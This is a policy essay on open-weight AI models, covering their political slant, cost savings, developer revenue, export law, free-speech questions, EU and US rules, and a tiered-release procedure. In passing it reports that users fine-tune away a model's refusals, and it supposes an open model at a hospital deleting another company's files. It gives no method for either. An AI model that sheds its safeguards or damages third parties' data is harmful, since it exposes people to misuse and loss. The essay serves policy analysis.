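Users can remove at least some political refusals from an open model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 and published a version, R1 1776, that it said would answer questions the original avoided. Research on safeguards gives reason to expect this, since political refusals are trained into a model much like refusals to help with crime.

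But most people who adapt a model are not trying to change its politics. A Thai court that fine-tunes Qwen on its own judgments will probably leave the model's answers about Taiwan mostly unchanged, and converting a model to run on a different chip is not meant to change its answers. A slanted answer is also harder to notice than a refusal. A teacher will notice that a model won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but may not notice that its summary of a border dispute leaves out one side's case. The slant can therefore survive in many copies, even though a determined user could remove much of it.

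It is harder to show that the slant influences anyone. Much of the traffic in the usage figures comes from agents doing jobs such as programming, where Taiwan rarely comes up. A school tutor or a news app built on the same model would matter more, but download counts do not show how a model is used. The studies of downloads and tokens did not measure users' political views, so they cannot show that adopting a model changes opinions.

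The spread of Chinese open models has had little visible effect on foreign policy either. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers engage with these models about as much as Chinese researchers do, yet the US government spent the summer of 2026 considering sanctions on the companies that make them. The United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Qwen but still chose American chips for its government cloud. Wide use gave some American businesses a reason to defend their access to open-weight models, as the Business Software Alliance did before lawmakers in December. That may help Chinese developers keep their customers, but it gives the Chinese government no obvious leverage on other issues.

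### How much money open models save

Nagle and Yue (2025) made the most detailed estimate of savings in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They combined OpenRouter's price and usage records with scores from two benchmarking sites to find cases where customers used a closed model even though an open one scored higher and cost less. They estimated that switching would have saved those customers between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter alone in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what customers spent there.

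Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so they scaled their result up using an investment firm's figure of $35.1 billion for the whole market. This gave an estimate of $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Customers could have made these savings but did not. Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would have lost only $350 million to $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones.

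The larger estimate assumes that benchmark scores are a fair guide to quality. Open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, so some customers who seemed to be wasting money may have been paying for a better model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that others may have trusted the supplier more or wanted to avoid the cost of switching. But their figures leave out models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines, where the gains could be large.

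Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, an industry body that promotes open-source software, and presented the results on the foundation's website in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. The foundation's members benefit from the conclusion that companies should use more open models, but the paper explains its method and main limitations clearly enough for a sceptic to argue with them.

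When buyers save money by switching to open models, the sellers of closed models lose revenue. If French companies switched from American closed models to open ones, most of the money would stay in France, whereas if American companies did the same, much of it would move from one group of American companies to another.

Customers have since made part of the switch. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models handled an average of 80% of tokens, but by November 2026 they handled less than a quarter. The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix, attributes 28% of this fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input. Total spending still rose to 8.4 times its January level, because customers used 52 times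 as many tokens.

Governments mostly want higher productivity, and a lower price is weak evidence of that. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). A company that generated a billion output tokens a month would save $45,600 by using GLM-5.2. If its engineers cost $100 an hour, 456 extra hours a month correcting the cheaper model's mistakes would cancel the saving. Nagle and Yue estimated spending but did not measure what customers produced with either kind of model, so we cannot tell from their estimate whether open models make a factory or hospital more productive.

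### How developers earn from models they give away

A developer that publishes its weights can still make money, but each way of doing so has a weakness:

| Source of income | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to its own model | Moonshot's API for Kimi K3 | Other companies can host the same weights for less |
| Licence fees | K3's terms for large hosting companies | Hosts can choose a model with a freer licence |
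| Cloud sales | Alibaba offers Qwen to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa | Customers can run Qwen on another company's cloud |
| Chip sales | Nvidia publishes models that run well on its processors | Few developers make chips |
| Selling a stronger closed model | Alibaba has kept its most advanced version on its own cloud | The best model is no longer open |

Hosting is the most obvious source of income for a developer of open models, but competition limits it. Nagle and Yue explain that companies hosting the same open model push its price down towards the cost of computing. A host that did not pay to train the model can charge a price so low that a developer matching it would have nothing left to cover training costs.

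A developer can lead the rankings without earning much. At OpenRouter's average price of $0.14 per million tokens, the 65 trillion tokens that went through DeepSeek's most popular model in one week would bring in about $9 million. The companies hosting the model would have to share that and pay for their chips, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is only part of DeepSeek's income, since it also sells access directly.

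Alibaba and Nvidia can cover any shortfall from open models with cloud and chip sales, but a start-up such as Moonshot has to earn more from the model itself or keep finding investors.

### Meta's retreat and the movement in the other direction

Meta was once the main supplier of open models. Lambert and Brand, who tracked the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month, found that Llama accounted for 37.4% of open-model traffic there in January 2025. By August, after the release of Llama 4, no Llama model was in the top ten. Meta has since held back a frontier model while still publishing smaller ones. Google has long done much the same, releasing open Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed.

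Several Chinese companies became more open over the same period. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other releases in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face attributes this to the success of DeepSeek's R1. A company that is behind has little to lose by publishing its model and may gain a reputation, but it has a reason to keep the model closed once customers will pay for it. The Chinese companies could therefore stop releasing their models openly when they catch up.

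Hugging Face cites research finding that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. People can keep using a model for years, as national projects based on Llama do, but new developers will look for a newer one. This limits how long a country can keep the influence that open models bring.

### Whether the models needed a government's help

Open models from Europe, the United States and China have each led the field in turn, and these shifts have not closely followed government policy. Thanks to Mistral, European models were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, more than two years before the EU published its open-source strategy. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 4%. Llama did best in 2024, when the US government had only decided not to restrict open weights. The Chinese government had endorsed open source in AI since 2017, but Chinese releases took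 off only after R1 appeared in January 2025.

In each case, the lead followed the release of a strong free model. These dates suggest that an official endorsement alone is not enough to take the lead. Government support may have helped produce the models, though, for example by paying for researchers' education or computing power.

America's experience since its 2025 plan provides no better evidence that promotion works. OpenAI released gpt-oss within weeks of the plan, too soon for the plan to have prompted its training, and the Chinese lead in downloads kept growing. This does not prove that the plan failed, because American models might have done even worse without it. American developers seem to lack models more than they lack users. Six months after its release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.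 Paying for more good models would therefore probably increase American influence more than encouraging people to use the existing ones.

Jin and colleagues came closest to measuring a policy's effect, but they studied American export controls. They counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub before and after major US policy announcements. Copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around restrictions on advanced chips, which is consistent with the controls pushing Chinese developers towards open models.

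The comparison cannot show that the controls caused the increase, because another event in the same weeks, such as the release of a popular model, could have caused it. It also cannot measure the effect of promotion, since both countries already had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened.

South Korea's government chose five companies in mid-2025 to build national models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at once. The programme probably helped, but all five were established technology companies that might have released models anyway, and the list reflects attention more than lasting use.

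None of these studies or cases isolates the effect of a government's promotion of open models. A government could measure it by offering computing time to developers who promise to publish their weights, and choosing recipients by lottery from equally qualified applicants. It could then compare how many models the winners and losers released, and how many people were still using them a year later.

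## Whether release can be restricted, and rules short of a ban

It is hard to show that promoting open models gets governments what they want, and governments may not be able to restrict them at all. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. In the United States, the first difficulty is that export law excludes nearly everything that is already public.

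### Why published weights fall outside export law

The US Export Administration Regulations control technology and software that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner inside it. They do not cover unclassified material made public without restrictions on sharing it further. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting a file on a website open to everyone counts as making it public. A developer who puts weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence therefore needs no export licence, whoever downloads them.

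The same section makes two exceptions: some encryption software stays under control after publication, as does any file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make the frame of a gun. Weights resemble the gun file more than a scientific paper, since a machine can use them without anyone understanding them. Published weights are free of export control because the government has chosen not to control them. The Commerce Department added the gun exception in 2020 and could try to write another for the weights of models above some level of ability.

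The US Commerce Department explicitly exempted published model weights from its diffusion rule of January 2025 because officials judged that their benefits then outweighed their risks. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the rule was the first to put any model's weights under export control, although WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the department did not think any existing model met its threshold. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule "does not in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

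The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful, measured by training computation, than the best open one, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains. If a company had published an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled, apparently even if the company was Chinese. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep an ability from rivals, because a licence requirement cannot keep from them what they can already download. But it also meant that any developer with enough chips could loosen American export controls by publishing an open model.

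The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, but the laws behind it remained, and in June 2026 the department used them to issue an order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the order as an "is informed" requirement, in which officials tell a company in writing that a particular export now needs a licence.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets an answer, which the order left unsettled. The essay points out that the weights never leave the United States in such a case. With an open model, the weights themselves cross the border. Washington has therefore applied export law to hosted access, which fits that law poorly, while exempting open weights, which fit it well.

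### Where a government could still step in

Export controls on digital goods have fared far worse than those on physical goods, as Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes. Khawam still expects them to work on open models at the right chokepoints. A model passes through several points on its way to a user where a government could try to stop it:

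| Point of control | What a government could do | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Require tests or a licence | Developers in other countries, and stolen weights |
| Download sites | Order the removal of a file | Copies already made, and sites abroad |
| Companies that sell access to open models | Forbid them to serve a model, or make them liable for it | Anyone with suitable servers |
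| Computing power | Limit chip sales, or make cloud companies check their customers | Small models, and chips already sold |

Governments have the most control before publication, when only the developer has copies and officials know whom to contact. At that stage, officials could in principle send an American developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Nobody has tested whether the developer could get around the letter by publishing anyway and then relying on the exemption for published material.

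A government can still make a large model harder to use after it is published. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent access from a company that a government can identify and penalize. Lawfare describes discussions in Washington of sanctions and of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either could lead American cloud companies to stop offering K3 within days. Banks and fraudsters that relied on those companies would then have to run the model on their own hardware, but a foreign intelligence service would barely be affected.

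Developers could also check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. A single customer who passed the check could also defeat it by sharing the file.

Controls on computing power don't cover the smallest models, which have caused some of the clearest harm. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people use models far below the 2023 executive order's size threshold to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.

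### Whether weights are speech

A licensing rule in the United States would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Some courts have treated source code as protected speech, and NTIA records the argument that weights deserve the same treatment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison on the grounds that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

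Mark and Scher (2025) agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they conclude that a rule against open release would be an administrative prior restraint, in which officials decide in advance whether someone may publish. American courts distrust such restraints more than punishment after publication. Mark and Scher also say that an agency would need authority from Congress, which would make a ban imposed by letter fragile.

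Because the law is unsettled, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must prove that the film may be banned, act within a short fixed time, and allow a prompt court decision.

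If these conditions applied to model weights, they would limit what testing could achieve. A laboratory trial of whether novices can make a virus takes months, so a regulator with 30 days to decide would have to rely on quicker and cruder evidence. Because the regulator would have to prove the danger, it would also lose most cases in which the evidence was uncertain.

### When another country keeps releasing

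The most common argument against restriction is that someone else will publish a similar model. NTIA accepted this argument in 2024, writing that if other capable countries do not restrict open weights, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy".

Events in June 2026 seem to support this, although they show only that alternatives were already on their way. Within days of the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as free of borders, Lawfare reports, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer can have trained its model in response to the order, because training takes longer than that.

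How much a national ban on releasing open models would limit attackers depends on which country is ahead. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December 2026. An attacker who wanted the strongest free model would therefore have been unaffected if the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo. If the Chinese government had blocked every Chinese release, the attacker would have had to use a model about three months behind. If both governments had acted, the best remaining model would probably have been European and even further behind.

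One country's limits are therefore almost useless unless the model is ahead of every open rival, and then they help only as long as the lead lasts. The American government would gain little from restricting today's American open models, but it could gain months by delaying one that surpassed Chinese open models. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to fix things.

The argument also relies on the assumption that other countries will not change their behaviour. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control, and China's draft export catalogue would give Beijing a routine way to refuse permission for releases. Chinese and American officials could each excuse every release by pointing to the other country's. If both countries fear the same criminals, each would give up less by agreeing to test models before release than by acting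 alone.

### Who a restriction delays

Even an effective limit delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with two groups that look for a substitute while a model stays closed. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, copy a model through distillation or buy access through intermediaries, while ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, mostly cannot. Each group finds a substitute at random, at a steady rate λ per year, so its chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt).

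Release raises each group's chance of having the model or a substitute at time t by the chance that the group would not yet have found a substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they take an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years to find one. After one year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would have raised the attackers' chance of having the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

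Commey warns against reading this as a case for release. Opportunists, such as a teenager who would attack a school network if it were easy, have hardly any other way to get the AI model, so release gives them nearly the full 100 points. Commey also counts the irreversibility of open release against it. In Commey's fuller calculations, controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards each come out best under some assumptions. The rates are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones, so Commey's model is more useful for finding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

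It is particularly helpful on the idea of letting defenders go first. An early window gives them a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With attackers at 0.95 and a three-month window, defenders who need one month on average have an 89% chance of getting the head start. Defenders who need six months have a 35% chance, and extending their window to a year raises it only to 64%. Since many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for years, helping them install fixes faster may protect them more than a longer delay would.

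### The European rule

A complete ban would thus be hard to carry out, and a ban by one country alone would often achieve little. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still have duties to reduce risk. The European Union has gone furthest in writing such duties into law.

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties. Open-source providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers based outside Europe also do not have to appoint a representative there.

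To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require large users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for that reason, regardless of its abilities.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. According to the Act's preamble, early notice matters most for a planned open release because it is harder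 to make a model comply with the Act once the weights are public. The Commission may order a provider to withdraw a model, but this would do little about copies on other people's machines.

The Act covers few of the people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues note that the code of practice accompanying the Act acknowledges this difficulty and emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release.

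These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had full powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it will act against a developer in Hangzhou with no European office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so the Commission has more influence over a company that also sells cloud services in Europe.

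### State laws and proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, though states have gone further than the federal government. The White House's review of advanced models is voluntary and exempts open models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the exemption may be a sign that the administration wants more open models made domestically.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and makes no exception for open ones. Under the law, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. Developers of these models must publish a report each time they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining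 how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require safety frameworks and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing a model. A large company could release a dangerous model in California after describing the danger accurately, and would face legal risk under SB 53 mainly if it described the danger falsely or broke its own framework. Incident reports are also less useful for open models, because their developers will often learn of an attack from the news.

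Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would add the power to say no. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. None has passed. They differ in ways that matter a good deal for open weights:

| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Likely effect on an open release |
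|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The power to block helps only if the regulator learns of the danger before publication |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | The developer has to wait for a decision, so the regulator can act while it still matters |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could see a model early, and the developer might have to answer for copies it cannot control |

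The last column is an inference from those provisions. Liability is the hardest to predict. If an open model running at a hospital deletes another company's files, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the original weights or in the hospital's fine-tuning. A closed provider can limit such claims by monitoring its service, but an open developer cannot monitor copies that others run, and a small one might be unable to get insurance.

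### Tiered release as a procedure

All these rules impose duties based on a model's size or its maker's revenue. Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiered release, in which how widely a developer shares a model depends on how dangerous it proves in testing. They want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because no common standard exists.

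Tse and colleagues supply much of the detail that such a standard would need. They use two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. Combining the two proposals with the options in Commey's model gives a procedure like this:

1. Check whether the model is near the frontier in any dangerous ability. If it is not, publish it without further tests.
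2. Build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from the weights, and test that.
3. Compare the results with the thresholds for each kind of harm.
4. Below every yellow line, publish the weights.
5. Between yellow and red, offer the model through a monitored service or to vetted defenders, and set a date for reconsidering the weights.
6. Above any red line, keep the weights private until society's defences improve enough to move the line.

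The screening step keeps the burden off most developers. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most-downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule written for the largest would make no sense for the smallest.

Comparing a model with the thresholds requires more than a test score. Tse and colleagues also ask where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope. For example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software is more dangerous when hospitals are slow to install updates, even if its weights haven't changed.

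Staged access needs institutions that barely exist. Somebody has to decide which hospitals and researchers count as vetted.

Özcan and colleagues compare such vetting with restricted access to medical databases, and say the idea would need to be carefully redesigned for AI. They expect it to begin with voluntary efforts and become binding law only later. Until then, a developer can still publish a model that fails the developer's own test.

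### A safe harbour in exchange for tested releases

Developers would have more reason to submit to tests if they got something in return. The leading American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to laboratories that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

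The proposal responds to the complaint that American open releases are one-off decisions, so a software company cannot plan around the next one and often starts with Qwen or DeepSeek instead. It also makes testing a condition of receiving a benefit, which avoids most of the free-speech problem because a laboratory that dislikes the terms can decline them.

Its reach is limited for the same reason. Chinese developers would not be part of the deal, and a start-up that publishes everything would gain little from permission to cooperate with rivals. The schedule could also weaken the tests, because an evaluator who fails a model two weeks before its promised date would disappoint the laboratory, its customers and the politicians who made the deal. Congress would need to make clear that a failed test suspends the schedule.

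### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American start-up with $80 million in annual revenue trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up wants to publish the weights under the MIT licence. In its tests, the most dangerous version it can build gives little help with biology but attacks simulated networks better than any open model yet released. That puts the model past the yellow line for hacking but short of the red one.

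| | EU AI Act | MONITOR Act | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the model under the rule | More than 10^25 FLOP | The regulator's definition of an advanced model | Hacking ability near the frontier |
| What the start-up does first | Notifies the Commission, tests, reduces risks | Applies for approval | Tests the worst version against the thresholds |
| Who decides on release | The start-up | The regulator | The start-up, under a common standard |
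| Probable result | Weights published, with a record of the risks | Published or refused | Defenders get access for three months, then the weights come out |

California's and New York's laws would not apply at all, because the model is below 10^26 operations.

The European rule produces the most information and the least delay, but a defender in Lyon would get a warning about the model's hacking ability on about the same day as attackers got the model. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could stop the release outright, which would help most if no comparable open model were about to appear. If Moonshot published one a month later, blocking the release would have protected the public for only that month, and the start-up would have lost its market.

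Tiered release fits this model best because the danger lies in hacking, and defenders can use early access to find and fix flaws. It would suit a model with dangerous biological abilities much less well, because three months is too short to prepare for a new virus. The start-up would also need money to serve the model during those three months, since it had planned to let others host it.

### Objections from both sides

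Officials like thresholds based on training computation because they can check them before a model exists, but the thresholds go out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) identifies parts of the American framework as vulnerable to the decline of pretraining, the long first stage of training that the thresholds were designed to measure. Z.ai, for example, improved GLM-5.3 through later training alone. People worried about safety conclude that a dangerous model could stay under the limit.

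Supporters of open models have the opposite fear, that a fixed limit will cover more and more ordinary models. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and Gibson Dunn expected the American one to rise, but a developer planning a two-year project cannot rely on either change. Thresholds based on ability avoid both problems, but they depend on tests that can miss what a model can do after later tampering. The most workable compromise seems to be using computation only to decide which models need testing, and using the test results to decide what happens next.

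Compliance also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. A rule meant to make open models safer could therefore leave only companies as large as Meta, Amazon and Alibaba able to release them, which would worry people who value open weights as a check on concentrated power. The states' revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, but a small company's weights can do as much damage as a large one's once they are public. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests. CAISI and UK AISI already examined K3 before its release, and they could offer start-ups the same service.

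Supporters of stricter rules object that under tiered release, a developer with a commercial interest still runs the tests and interprets the results. An independent evaluator would partly address this objection. Supporters of looser rules object that a regulator can always ask for one more test. A deadline would partly address that concern, if developers could release the weights unless the evaluator had shown by then that the model crossed a published threshold. But developers would then release some models while the evidence was still unclear.
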